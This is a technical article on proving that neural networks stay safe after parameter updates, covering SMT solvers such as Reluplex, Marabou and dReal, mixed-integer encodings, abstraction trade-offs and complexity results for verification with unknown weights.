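# Verifying neural network parameter updates with SMT solvers, and the abstractions that keep the check tractable

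## What is checked when a network's parameters change

Formal verification of a neural network proves mathematically that the trained network obeys a stated rule on every input in some range. The proof depends on the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning, repair or compression changes these numbers, so a proof for the old ones may not hold for the new ones. Verifying a parameter update means proving that the rule holds for the changed network, or for a range of possible changes at once. One tool for this is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers or bit strings has a solution.

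### Networks, properties and updates

Much of the work concerns feedforward networks with ReLU units. The input passes through a series of layers, each of which multiplies the incoming values by a matrix of weights, adds a list of biases, and applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to every result, which sets negative values to zero. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced a solver for these networks, writes the values of layer i as V_i = ReLU(W_i V_{i−1} + B_i). The weights and biases together form one list, θ. A parameter update is a second list u of the same length, and the updated network has parameters θ' = θ + u, in the notation of *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025). This definition covers updates from any source, including fine-tuning, rounding of the weights and a corrupted memory chip.

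A property consists of a precondition, which defines a region X of inputs, and a postcondition, which defines a set S of acceptable outputs. It holds if every input in X gives an output in S. Katz and colleagues worked with 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs, takes in the distance, angles and speeds of two aircraft, and scores each of five pieces of advice. One property is that if the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold. Such properties are deliberately narrow. Nobody can write down a formula for recognising a cat correctly, as Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, so verification checks rules that a good network should obey.

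Updates are frequent. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, describe a development cycle in which engineers fine-tune a network until it meets its specifications, deploy it, watch for inputs unlike the training data, and then write new specifications and repair it again. Each cycle requires another proof, which can take a long time. Reluplex needed 394,517 seconds (about 110 hours) to prove the clear-of-conflict threshold for 41 of the 45 aircraft networks, and it timed out on the other four. Solvers have become much faster since 2017, but by default they still start over when the network changes. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that branch-and-bound verifiers, which work through a tree of cases, begin again from a single node. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues add two more obstacles to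 full re-validation: it causes delay, and the original training data may no longer be available.

### One network, a set of networks, or a training procedure

"Is the update safe?" can mean three different things, and a proof of one does not automatically give the others.

It can mean that somebody has already chosen u and wants to know about that one network. Every weight in θ + u is then a known constant, and the only unknown is the input:

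for all x in X, f(x; θ + u) is in S.

Checking an updated network with its new parameter values fixed is ordinary verification, and nearly all existing tools address it. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) treats the parameters θ as a fixed vector. So does the field's annual competition, in which each instance consists of one property, one network and a time limit. The 2026 benchmarks, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), include an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but this does not show that anyone can verify arbitrary weight changes in a network of that size.

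The question can also concern an update set U, for instance every network whose weights each lie within 0.2 of their old values:

for all θ' in U and all x in X, f(x; θ') is in S.

Now the weights are unknowns alongside the input. One proof covers infinitely many updates, so an engineer who stays inside U never has to run the verifier again. But the formula is much harder to solve, because unknown weights multiply unknown inputs. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) proposes a network whose weights are intervals, so that its verification result holds for any update inside them. The latest version of NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, handles weight perturbations. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues search for the largest safe region they can find around θ, but their condition is on an average score over a data distribution, which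 is weaker than a condition on every input.

The question can also be about a training procedure M, which takes the current parameters θ and a new dataset D and returns an update. The question is then whether θ + M(θ, D) is safe for every D that M might receive. Here the unknown is the dataset, which determines the new weights. If every update M can return lies in a set U that has been verified as safe, the answer is yes. If U contains an unsafe update, the question stays open, because M might never produce that update. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues enforce safety by moving whatever update M returns to the nearest point in a verified U. They also note that a proof of safety does not show that the network has learned its new task, since a procedure that never changes anything is safe as long as the starting network is.

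### How a failed search becomes a proof

An SMT solver searches for solutions, so the engineer gives it the negation of the property, which states that some input in X has an output outside S. If the solver finds such an input, it is a counterexample and the property is false. If the solver establishes that no such input exists, the formula is "unsatisfiable" and the property holds. The competition uses the same convention, so its specifications describe counterexamples and "unsatisfiable" counts as proven.

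Most solvers divide this work between a search over true and false and a specialist for arithmetic, an arrangement known as DPLL(T). Monniaux (2016), in *A Survey of Satisfiability Modulo Theory*, gives a small example:

(x ≥ 0 or 2x + y ≥ 1) and y ≥ 0 and x + y ≤ −1.

The Boolean search treats the four inequalities as switches a, b, c and d, without using their arithmetic, and looks for a setting that makes "(a or b) and c and d" true. It first tries a, c and d on, with b off. The theory solver then checks the arithmetic. If x and y are both at least 0, their sum cannot be −1 or less, so the solver returns a new rule that a, c and d are never all on together. The Boolean search next tries b, c and d on, with a off. This also fails, because y ≥ 0 and x + y ≤ −1 give x ≤ −1, and adding the last two inequalities gives 2x + y ≤ −2, which contradicts b. These two checks rule out infinitely many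 pairs (x, y). Once the second rule is added, no setting of the switches remains, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

The constraints a theory solver can handle depend on its theory. Linear real arithmetic allows a product only when one of its factors is a constant, so it includes 0.7·x but not w·x when both w and x are unknown. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming, efficiently decides whether any list of linear inequalities can be satisfied. Nonlinear arithmetic allows products of unknowns but takes far more computation. Choosing between checking one fixed network and checking a set of networks therefore also affects the choice of theory. When the weights are constant, everything in a ReLU network is linear except the ReLUs. Bit-vector arithmetic works on fixed-length strings of bits, as a processor does, so 255 + 1 is 0 in eight unsigned bits. It suits networks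 whose weights are stored as small integers.

### Case splits and Reluplex

A ReLU with input z and output y has two linear cases. Either z ≥ 0 and y = z (the unit is active), or z < 0 and y = 0 (it is inactive). A general SMT solver can treat this as an ordinary "or", but a network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10^90 for an aircraft network with 300 units. Katz and colleagues proved that the verification problem is NP-complete even for simple properties, so no known method is fast on every case.

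Reluplex puts off splitting each ReLU into an active and an inactive case. It gives each ReLU an input variable z and an output variable y, and at first doesn't require that y = max(0, z). Simplex steps bring the variables within their limits. The solver then picks a ReLU that violates y = max(0, z), changes one variable to fit the other, fixes any constraints this breaks elsewhere, and repeats. It splits a ReLU only after repairing it five times. It also tightens the lower and upper limits on every variable as it runs, and a ReLU whose input can no longer be negative, or no longer positive, needs no split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest. The proof of the clear-of-conflict threshold took about 1.5 million splits over 41 networks, or about 37,000 per network, a tiny fraction of the 2^300 possible combinations of cases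 in each.

Reluplex was also compared with general-purpose solvers on eight easy queries, each with a four-hour limit. The SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 finished none, Yices and MathSat finished two each, and the optimiser Gurobi finished three. Reluplex finished all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. All eight queries had solutions, so the comparison measures how fast each solver finds an example. The tests on the aircraft properties give stronger evidence of how well Reluplex proves that no solution exists.

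Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, still uses the DPLL(T) framework but searches differently within it. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) explains that the solver now adds up how badly the current values violate the ReLU constraints, tries to reduce that total to zero, and splits on the constraint that influences it most. It can also produce a certificate for an "unsatisfiable" answer, which a separate program checks, so the user need not trust the whole solver. By 2026, SMT solvers had become hard to distinguish from their rivals. NeuralSAT, fourth in that year's competition, is built on DPLL(T), while the winner, α,β-CROWN, combines fast bounds on each neuron with its own search over cases.

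### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, and it can express the same case split with a single 0-or-1 variable. Suppose bounds l and u are known for the ReLU's input z, with l below zero and u above. Tjeng and colleagues then replace y = max(0, z) by

y ≤ z − l(1 − a), y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≥ 0, with a equal to 0 or 1.

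If l = −1 and u = 2, setting a = 1 gives y = z with z ≥ 0, and setting a = 0 gives y = 0 with z ≤ 0. So a indicates whether the ReLU is active, and the solver branches on it much as an SMT solver does. If the bounds show that z never changes sign, a is unnecessary, which is why Tjeng and colleagues spend effort on good bounds before the main search begins. Their verifier found the smallest input change that fools a network two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex, and it handled networks with over 100,000 ReLUs. This formulation still treats the weights as constants. If the weights are unknown, the constraints contain products of variables, and the problem changes from a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) to a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program (MIQCP).

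### A network with two weights

A network with one input, one ReLU and two weights is small enough to check by hand:

f(x) = v·ReLU(w·x), with w = v = 1 and x between 0 and 1.

The property is that f(x) is at most 1.5. The update set lets each weight move by 0.2 in either direction, so w and v each lie between 0.8 and 1.2. The negation, in a form that an SMT solver for nonlinear arithmetic could read, is

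Suppose a network has one input x, one ReLU unit with output h, and weights w and v, and an update may leave each weight anywhere between 0.8 and 1.2. To check that the network's output v·h never exceeds 1.5 for inputs between 0 and 1, an SMT solver searches for values that satisfy 0.8 ≤ w ≤ 1.2 and 0.8 ≤ v ≤ 1.2 and 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and z = w·x and ((z ≥ 0 and h = z) or (z < 0 and h = 0)) and v·h > 1.5. If no such values exist, the bound holds for every update in that range.

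The inactive case is impossible, because w is positive and x is not negative. In the active case h = w·x, so the last condition becomes v·w·x > 1.5. But the three factors are largest at 1.2, 1.2 and 1, and their product there is 1.44. No solution exists, and the property holds for every network in the update set. (The two weights could in fact each move by a little over 0.22 before the product reached 1.5.)

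The same check is linear for a single given update. If w = 1.2 and v = 0.9, the output is 0.9 × 1.2 × x, which is never more than 1.08. Now suppose a training procedure takes two steps, and no step can change a weight by more than 0.1. Every result is then inside the update set, so the procedure is safe on any data. Three steps could move each weight by 0.3, and if both weights reached 1.3, the output could be as high as 1.3 × 1.3 = 1.69, which is over the limit. The three-step procedure may still be safe, because there may be no dataset that drives both weights up at every step.

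### Right answers, missing answers and approximations

A method is *sound* if it never declares an unsafe case safe. If the limit in the example is lowered to 1.4, the property fails, because 1.44 > 1.4. Someone who tested only w = v = 1 and w = v = 1.1 would see outputs of at most 1.21 and conclude that the property holds, so testing is unsound as a method of proof. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, searches selected inputs and answers "unsatisfiable" if none of the outputs it finds violates the property. Its developer describes those answers as high-confidence but unsound. The competition weights soundness heavily, awarding ten points for a correct result and deducting 150 for an incorrect one.

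A method that is sound in theory can also be unsound in practice, because most proofs assume exact real numbers and most solvers calculate with rounded ones. Katz and colleagues monitored the accumulated error in Reluplex and corrected it when it grew too large, but they did not claim a guarantee. Ladner and colleagues note that the network's own output near a limit can depend on the software version and the order of the additions.

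Conversely, a *complete* method always finds a proof when the property holds. With a limit of 1.45, it must eventually prove the property in the example, since 1.44 < 1.45. A complete solver can still leave questions open under a time limit, but for one classifier of handwritten digits, Tjeng and colleagues settled every test image, finding a successful attack for 4.38% of them and proving robustness for the rest.

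Methods that give up completeness usually do so through *abstraction*, which replaces the original with something simpler that covers all its behaviours. In the example, one could drop w and x and keep only the fact that the hidden value h lies between 0 and 1.3. This range is correct but wider than necessary, and it gives an output of at most 1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56. Because this bound is above 1.5, the proof fails even though the property holds, which is called a *false alarm*. With the tighter range from 0 to 1.2, the same abstraction gives a bound of 1.44 and the proof succeeds. Singh and colleagues describe this as a general trade-off, in which more precise abstractions take more computation.

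Of the widely used abstractions, *interval bound propagation* (IBP) needs the least computation. It computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, layer by layer. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) applies it to networks with fixed weights and varying inputs. The method stores each range as a midpoint μ and a radius r, which a layer with weights W and bias b turns into Wμ + b and |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of W's entries. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice. When the weights also vary, IBP must multiply ranges. In the example, w·x lies between 0 and 1.2, the ReLU changes nothing, and multiplying by v gives a range from 0 to 1.44. This range is exact because each unknown appears only once. When an unknown appears more than once, the range can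 be too wide. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is always 0, IBP subtracts the range from 0 to 1 from itself and returns −1 to 1, because it treats the two terms as independent.

Two further quantities measure how far the parameters can move before the property fails. The *margin* is the distance between the network's current score and the value at which the property would fail. The highest output before any update is 1, so the margin is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. A *parameter-space Lipschitz bound* is a number L such that moving the parameters by a distance r, within a stated region, changes the score by at most L times r. The highest output is w·v, and its gradient within the update set has length at most √(1.2² + 1.2²), or about 1.70. The farthest corner of the set is √(0.2² + 0.2²), or about 0.28, from the starting point. The change is therefore at most about 0.48, which is less than the margin, so the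 property holds for the whole set and no search through cases is needed. The bound slightly overestimates the true change of 0.44, so with a limit of 1.45 the check would raise a false alarm.

*Quantisation* stores numbers at a few fixed levels and rounds each weight to the nearest one. This makes the set of possible networks finite, but rounding also changes the weights, so it is itself an update. If the levels are 0.25 apart, a weight of 1.2 becomes 1.25. The corner of the update set that gave 1.44, which was safe, now gives 1.25 × 1.25 = 1.5625, which is unsafe.

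## A direct check with the weights as unknowns: the dReal experiments of 2019

Engineers usually evaluate a network with rounded weights by running it on test examples. Murthy, Das and Islam (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks to Parameter Quantization*, tried to replace this testing with proof. They made every weight an unknown and gave the resulting formula to dReal, an SMT solver for nonlinear arithmetic over the real numbers. Their intended devices were phones and wearables, which store weights at low precision because they have little memory.

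Rounding each weight to the nearest multiple of 0.01 moves it by at most 0.005. A proof that covers every network whose weights are each within 0.005 of their old values therefore covers this rounding, along with many updates that rounding would never produce.

### Definitions of robustness

Write p₀ for the trained parameters, p for the changed ones, and f(x; p) for the network's score on input x, a number between 0 and 1. The condition |p − p₀| ≤ δ means that no single parameter moves by more than δ, so the update set is a parameter box with equal sides. Murthy and colleagues call a network (δ, ε)-robust at an input x₀ if

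for all p with |p − p₀| ≤ δ, |f(x₀; p₀) − f(x₀; p)| ≤ ε.

The network is (δ, ε)-robust over an input domain D if the same holds for every x in D.

A change in score need not change the decision. A score that rises from 0.7 to 0.9 leaves the label alone, while a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 flips it if the threshold is 0.5. Murthy and colleagues therefore add a label-preserving version, δ-robustness, which requires the old and new networks to give the same label for every p in the box. This can again apply to one input or to all of D. Over a whole domain it is hardly ever true, because inputs on the decision boundary, where the score equals the threshold l, flip under almost any update. Their last definition exempts the inputs near the boundary. It requires the label to stay the same only where

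|f(x; p₀) − l| ≥ σ.

Here σ is a distance in score, so it does not directly say how far apart two inputs are.

Their smallest network shows how these definitions differ. It guesses a cat's sex from two measurements, which the paper calls height H and weight W:

z = −3.515 + 0.0758·H + 1.181·W, y = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The second formula is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and equals 0.5 at z = 0. The label is "male" if y is at least 0.5. For H = 10 and W = 2.4, z is about 0.077 and the score is about 0.519. If each of the three parameters can change by up to δ, z can change by at most δ × (1 + 10 + 2.4). For δ = 0.005 that is 0.067, so z stays positive and the label stays "male". For δ = 0.01 it is 0.134, and some updates change the label to "female". The score is only 0.019 from the threshold, so a definition with σ = 0.02 would exempt this cat.

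### The formula sent to the solver

As before, the solver receives the negation. For (δ, ε)-robustness over a domain it is

there exist p and x such that p₀ − δ ≤ p ≤ p₀ + δ and x_min ≤ x ≤ x_max and |f(x; p₀) − f(x; p)| > ε.

The network appears in this formula twice, once with its old weights as constants and once with unknown weights, and both copies receive the same unknown input. To check labels instead, one replaces the last condition by

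(f(x; p₀) ≤ l and f(x; p) > l) or (f(x; p₀) > l and f(x; p) ≤ l),

and adds |f(x; p₀) − l| ≥ σ for the version with the exemption.

The formulas in the paper differ from these in two important ways. Murthy and colleagues print the second half of the label condition as "f(x; p₀) < l and f(x; p) ≥ l", which describes another upward crossing. With that formula, an "unsatisfiable" result would not rule out a cat's label changing from male to female. Their domain-wide formulas also contain x₀ where the unknown x belongs. These are probably slips in the write-up, since the results cover both classes.

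### What the two answers mean

dReal works with a numerical tolerance. Its developers call this δ too, but here it will be τ, to keep it apart from the change in the weights. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, define the two possible answers. They first rewrite the formula so that it contains only equations of the form g = 0, joined by "and" and "or". They then weaken it by replacing each equation with |g| ≤ τ. The solver must return one of these:

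- "unsat", if the original formula has no solution;
- "τ-sat", if the weakened formula has a solution.

An "unsat" answer means that the original formula has no solution, so it proves the property just as it would with an exact solver. If only the weakened formula has a solution, the solver may return either answer, so "τ-sat" doesn't guarantee that the original formula has a solution.

The two-weight network from the previous section had a highest output of 1.44. Suppose an engineer uses dReal, with its default tolerance of τ = 0.001, to check whether v·w·x can exceed 1.5. Even the weakened condition requires an output of about 1.499, so dReal must return "unsat". If the limit is 1.4405, the property still holds, but the weakened condition requires only about 1.4395, which the network can reach. dReal may then return "τ-sat", and the engineer has to inspect the solution or try again with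 a smaller tolerance.

The solver searches by branch-and-prune. It starts from a box that gives each unknown a range, and cuts away parts that cannot contain a solution. Gao and colleagues give the example x = y², with x between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 4. If y is between 2 and 4, y² is at least 4, which is too large for x, so the solver cuts the range of y to 0 to 2. When it can cut no further, it splits a range and searches the two smaller boxes separately. The answer is "unsat" if every box ends up empty, and "τ-sat" if a box becomes very small without being emptied.

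Faulty arithmetic can still undermine an "unsat" answer. While building dReal, Gao, Kong and Clarke (2014), in *Proof Generation from Delta-Decisions*, found that a standard C library returned a value above 10^53 for the sine of −2.437592 in one rounding mode, although a sine is never above 1. Like Marabou, dReal can now produce certificates for its "unsat" answers, but the checker could not confirm some of them.

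### Is the exact question undecidable?

Murthy and colleagues justify the tolerance by saying that satisfiability of formulas over the real numbers is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. This is true of formulas that can include functions such as sine, but not of those limited to addition, multiplication and comparisons. An exact algorithm exists for those simpler formulas, though Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao (2018), in *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals*, describe the best-known method as doubly exponential.

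The networks in these experiments contain no sine, but their sigmoid outputs contain an exponential, and nobody knows whether the exact problem is decidable in that case. Isac, Zohar and colleagues proved in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) that deciding such properties for networks with sigmoids and similar units is equivalent to a problem Tarski posed in the 1950s, which is still open. *Verisig* (2018) notes that the reachability problem for sigmoid networks is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true. Gao and colleagues proved that their weakened problem, which allows a tolerance and uses bounded ranges, is decidable for polynomials, exponentials and sines.

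For the label-preserving definitions, one can drop the sigmoid and check the sign of z, because the score is at least 0.5 exactly when z is at least 0. That leaves sums, products and ReLUs, which the exact algorithm covers in principle.

### The experiments

Murthy and colleagues trained the cat classifier on 78% of a set of 144 cats, and it labelled 87.5% of the rest correctly. Their other two networks predict an athlete's sex from height and weight, using records of 11,538 competitors at the 2016 Olympics. Each has two inputs, three hidden nodes and one sigmoid output, for 13 parameters if every node has a bias. The network with ReLU hidden nodes reached 77.19% training accuracy, and the one with linear hidden nodes, which output their weighted sums unchanged, reached 77.36%.

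For each network, they estimated the largest change in score, ε, and the largest distance σ from the threshold at which a label could still flip, both over the whole input domain. The σ values are given for the male class first, then the female class.

| Largest parameter change δ | Value | Cat | Athlete, ReLU | Athlete, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | ε | 0.00691 | 0.166 | 0.545 |
| 0.01 | ε | 0.05054 | 0.0825 | 0.219 |
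| 0.005 | σ | 0.024, 0.021 | 0.082, 0.076 | 0.268, 0.218 |
| 0.01 | σ | 0.052, 0.04 | 0.165, 0.144 | 0.44, 0.34 |

The ε values for the athlete networks cannot all be right. When δ doubles from 0.005 to 0.01, ε falls from 0.166 to 0.0825 for the ReLU network and from 0.545 to 0.219 for the linear one. But the box for δ = 0.01 contains the box for δ = 0.005, so the true maximum change in score over the larger box must be at least as large as over the smaller one.

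The two halves of the table also conflict. A label flips only if the score moves at least from its old value to the threshold, so σ can never be larger than ε. It is larger in four of the six cases, which are both cat results and both athlete networks at δ = 0.01. An accidental swap of the two rows of athlete values would not fully explain this. Swapping them back would make ε rise with δ, but the linear network would then have ε = 0.219 and σ = 0.268 at δ = 0.005, which is still impossible, and the cat results would be unchanged.

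A likelier cause is how the numbers were computed. None of them comes from an "unsat" answer. Murthy and colleagues used dReal's minimisation mode, in which they defined ε by the equation |f(x; p₀) − f(x; p)| = ε and minimised −ε. According to Kong and colleagues, dReal treats such a problem as a search for a solution that no rival beats, so every rival must either break a constraint or do no better. The tolerance weakens this requirement too. A rival breaks an equation g = 0 if g > 0 or g < 0. After weakening, it is enough that g ≥ −τ or g ≤ τ, and every number satisfies at least one of those. So every rival counts as having broken the constraint, and the solver is free to return any achievable ε as if it were the largest. (Kong and colleagues did find values close to the known minima on 24 test problems, but 19 of those had no constraints.)

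If this is what happened, each reported ε is a change in score that some update causes, at least approximately, and the true maximum may be larger. It would have been safer to fix a value of ε, send dReal the negated formula, and repeat with smaller values for as long as the answer was "unsat", because each "unsat" proves that no update changes the score by more than that ε.

The σ values come from the same mode, though they look more plausible because they rise with δ in every column. Murthy and colleagues also print the σ problem with a condition that the label stays the same, when it should flip.

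### ReLU against linear activation

Murthy and colleagues conclude that the ReLU network is much more robust than the linear one. The ReLU network's ε is lower at each δ in the table, but if these values are only changes that the solver happened to find, they are just lower bounds on the largest possible change. The linear network's score could then move by at least about 0.545 and the ReLU network's by at least about 0.166, which doesn't establish which network has the larger maximum.

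The σ values support the claim better. For both classes and both sizes of update, the ReLU network's σ is less than half the linear network's. At δ = 0.01 the linear network has σ = 0.44 for males, so an athlete it scores as high as 0.94 could be relabelled. Murthy and colleagues also checked randomly chosen inputs one at a time, 1,000 of them for the cat classifier, and plotted which labels could flip. An "unsat" answer proves that no update of the size checked can flip the label of that one input. They read the plots for the athlete networks as also favouring ReLU.

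Even so, the comparison involves only one trained network of each kind. Robustness depends on the weights that training produced, and a second run could have produced different ones. For example, the linear network collapses to a single weighted sum followed by a sigmoid, like the cat classifier, so many different sets of 13 parameters compute the same function. An update of 0.01 affects some of these sets more than others. The results therefore suggest that this ReLU network was more robust than this linear one, but they don't establish a general advantage for ReLU.

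The exact question fits in a few lines and covers every update in the box and every input in the domain. Murthy and colleagues used a solver to check it for networks with about a dozen parameters, and left larger networks to future work.

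## Why the direct check becomes intractable

The athlete networks that Murthy and colleagues checked have three hidden nodes and 13 parameters. An ACAS Xu network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, with 12,500 weights between those layers alone. The solver has more cases to work through in a larger network. Unknown weights also make each case harder, because they change the kind of arithmetic the solver has to do.

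### Patterns, weight values and sequences

Verification researchers call the growth in the number of cases *state-space explosion*. In a check of parameter updates it has three sources.

The direct check becomes intractable partly because the number of possible ReLU on/off patterns grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs. The athlete network, with three ReLUs, has at most 8 patterns, while the aircraft network has up to 2^300. A verifier can avoid most of the case splits by bounding each ReLU's input, but unknown weights widen those bounds. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(w·x − 1.1) is always off if w = 1, but if w can rise to 1.2, the solver has to consider both the on and off cases.

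The number of possible networks also grows exponentially with the number of weights. If each of P weights can take k values, there are k^P networks. Letting each of the 13 athlete parameters move by up to 0.2 in either direction, in steps of 0.01, gives 41 values per parameter and about 9 × 10^20 networks. If an engineer can round each of the 12,500 aircraft weights either up or down, the number of possible networks has more than 3,700 digits. Real-valued weights can't be listed, so a solver like dReal splits their ranges instead, but halving each of P ranges once produces 2^P boxes.

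Sequences of updates are the third source of intractability. If every training step can use any one of 10 batches, 20 steps allow 10^20 sequences. Each step also computes new weights from the old ones, so an exact encoding of training needs a new copy of the network at every step. A network with three ReLUs, trained on one example per step, has up to 2^60 on/off patterns over 20 steps.

These numbers are upper limits, and a good solver skips nearly all of the cases, as Reluplex did on the aircraft networks. But Reluplex could solve each remaining case with little computation, because the constraints in each case are all linear when the weights are fixed.

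### From linear constraints to polynomials

A neuron adds up products w·h, where h is a value from the previous layer. When w and h are both unknown, the product is *bilinear*, which means that it is linear in either factor only while the other stays fixed. Layers then build up longer products. Three layers with one neuron each and no ReLUs compute

y = w₃·w₂·w₁·x,

a polynomial of degree 4 if the input is also unknown. An engineer can avoid writing out the long product by naming the intermediate values, as in h₁ = w₁·x, h₂ = w₂·h₁ and y = w₃·h₂, but every one of these equations still multiplies two unknowns.

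Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, ran into this while looking for the smallest weight change that corrects a wrong answer. Their example has two inputs, two hidden ReLUs and two outputs, and they add an unknown change, w₁ to w₈, to each of its eight weights. For the input (3, 4), the first output becomes

(1 + w₅)·ReLU(3(1 + w₁) + 4(−2 + w₃)) + (−1 + w₇)·ReLU(3(2 + w₂) + 4(−1 + w₄)).

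The input is constant here, and yet w₅ still multiplies w₁ and w₃.

Linear programming depends on a property of linear constraints: if two points satisfy them, so does the point halfway between them. Constraints that multiply two variables can break this property. For example, w·h = 1 holds at (0.5, 2) and (2, 0.5), but at their midpoint, (1.25, 1.25), the product is 1.5625. The simplex method therefore no longer applies, even after the solver has fixed every ReLU as on or off.

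### Wurm's theorem

In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, a preprint dated 25 September, Wurm (2026) uses complexity classes to describe how much harder this makes the problem.

A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. Deciding whether a fixed ReLU network can reach an unsafe output is in NP, because the on/off pattern of its ReLUs is a certificate that a linear program can check. The class ∃ℝ, short for "existential theory of the reals", contains the problems that translate quickly into asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Certificates are harder to find for these problems because a solution may be irrational, like that of w·w = 2, and nobody can write out all its digits. The class ∀ℝ contains the opposite problems, which ask whether such a system has no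 real solution. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class translates quickly into it. NP lies inside ∃ℝ, and most researchers expect ∃ℝ to be larger, though nobody has proved it.

Wurm considers a box of parameters, a region of inputs and a region of unsafe outputs, and asks whether some parameters in the box and some input together produce an unsafe output. His Theorem 6.4 establishes that this question is ∃ℝ-complete. It stays so under several restrictions:

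- every neuron is an identity node, which passes on its weighted sum unchanged;
- the network uses each parameter at most twice;
- no parameter can move by more than 1/P^c, where P is the number of parameters and c is any constant chosen in advance.

Identity networks with fixed weights are easy to check because the whole network is one linear map, so a linear program can decide the question. Shrinking the box doesn't make the problem easy again. Wurm also proves that, for ReLU networks, deciding whether every network in the box is safe on every input is ∀ℝ-complete.

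The proof translates a system of equations into a network. Each unknown in the system has its own short interval between ½ and 2, and each equation has the form a + b = c or a·b = 1. Abrahamsen, Miltzow and Seiferth had already shown that deciding whether such a system has a solution is ∃ℝ-complete. The network has a single input, fixed at 1. For each unknown a, a weight restricted to a's interval connects the input to a neuron, so the neuron can take any value that a can. Each equation a + b = c then becomes a linear condition on the outputs.

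The condition a·b = 1 needs a parameter q that the network uses in two connections. One multiplies q by the neuron for a, which gives m = q·a, and the other multiplies q by the input, which gives o = q. The unsafe region contains only outputs with o = b and m = 1, so q = b and therefore a·b = 1. For example, a = 0.8 and b = 1.25 satisfy the condition. If the two connections had separate weights, o = b and m = 1 could both hold without a·b = 1. With a = 0.8 and b = 1.3, for instance, a first weight of 1.25 and a second of 1.3 would satisfy both equations, although a·b = 1.04.

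For the safety question, Wurm measures how far each condition is from holding. If d is the error in one condition, its absolute value is ReLU(d) + ReLU(−d). The network outputs the sum of these absolute values, which is 0 only if every condition holds. The output is therefore above 0 for every network in the box exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

The theorem limits what mixed-integer programming can do. Deciding whether a MILP has a solution is an NP problem. If one could always translate the question about unknown weights into a MILP of polynomial size, every problem in ∃ℝ would also be in NP. As Wurm puts it, no such encoding exists unless ∃ℝ = NP, so adding the weights as extra variables to an existing MILP verifier cannot work in general. (Storing weights as bits gets rid of the real numbers, but exact checking can then be PSPACE-hard.)

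This worst-case result doesn't show that any particular trained network is hard to check. The proof also relies on exact equations, so it doesn't cover checks that allow a tolerance, such as dReal's. Wurm says he used a large language model to propose some definitions and draft arguments, and that he checked every proof himself. The reduction is short enough for readers to check too.

### If every weight is used only once

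In an ordinary fully connected network, each weight belongs to one connection and is used once per input. Wurm lists the complexity of this case, with a separate interval for each weight, as an open problem. There is a short argument that it is much easier than the shared case, but its steps are worth checking because Wurm leaves the question open.

Take one neuron and suppose that the values h₁, …, hₙ entering it are not negative, as is always true after a ReLU layer. Each weight wᵢ lies between constants lᵢ and uᵢ. For a given hᵢ, the product wᵢ·hᵢ can be any number from lᵢ·hᵢ to uᵢ·hᵢ and nothing else. If all the weights are at their lower limits, the neuron's sum is Σ lᵢ·hᵢ. If all are at their upper limits, it is Σ uᵢ·hᵢ. Moving all the weights gradually from the lower to the upper limits takes the sum through every value in between. So some choice of weights produces the sum z exactly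 when

Σ lᵢ·hᵢ ≤ z ≤ Σ uᵢ·hᵢ.

A bias with its own interval adds its lower limit to the left side and its upper limit to the right. The unknown weights no longer appear, and the l's and u's are constants, so both inequalities are linear in h and z.

The full encoding contains these two inequalities for every neuron and the usual on/off case for each ReLU. Any network in the box satisfies these constraints. Conversely, if a solver finds neuron values that satisfy them, each neuron has weights in the box that produce its value. These weights can be chosen without conflict because no two neurons use the same weight. The encoding is therefore an exact MILP with one binary variable per ReLU.

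For the earlier two-weight network, the constraints are 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, 0.8x ≤ z ≤ 1.2x, h = ReLU(z) and 0.8h ≤ y ≤ 1.2h. The largest possible y is 1.44, the same as before. If the solver returns x = 1, z = 1.1 and y = 1.21, the weights are w = z/x = 1.1 and v = y/h = 1.1.

The encoding also gives tighter bounds than interval bound propagation (IBP). Suppose two hidden neurons receive the same x through weights between 0.8 and 1.2, and the output is their difference. The linear constraints give the true output range of −0.4 to 0.4 because they use the same x for both neurons, whereas IBP gives −1.2 to 1.2.

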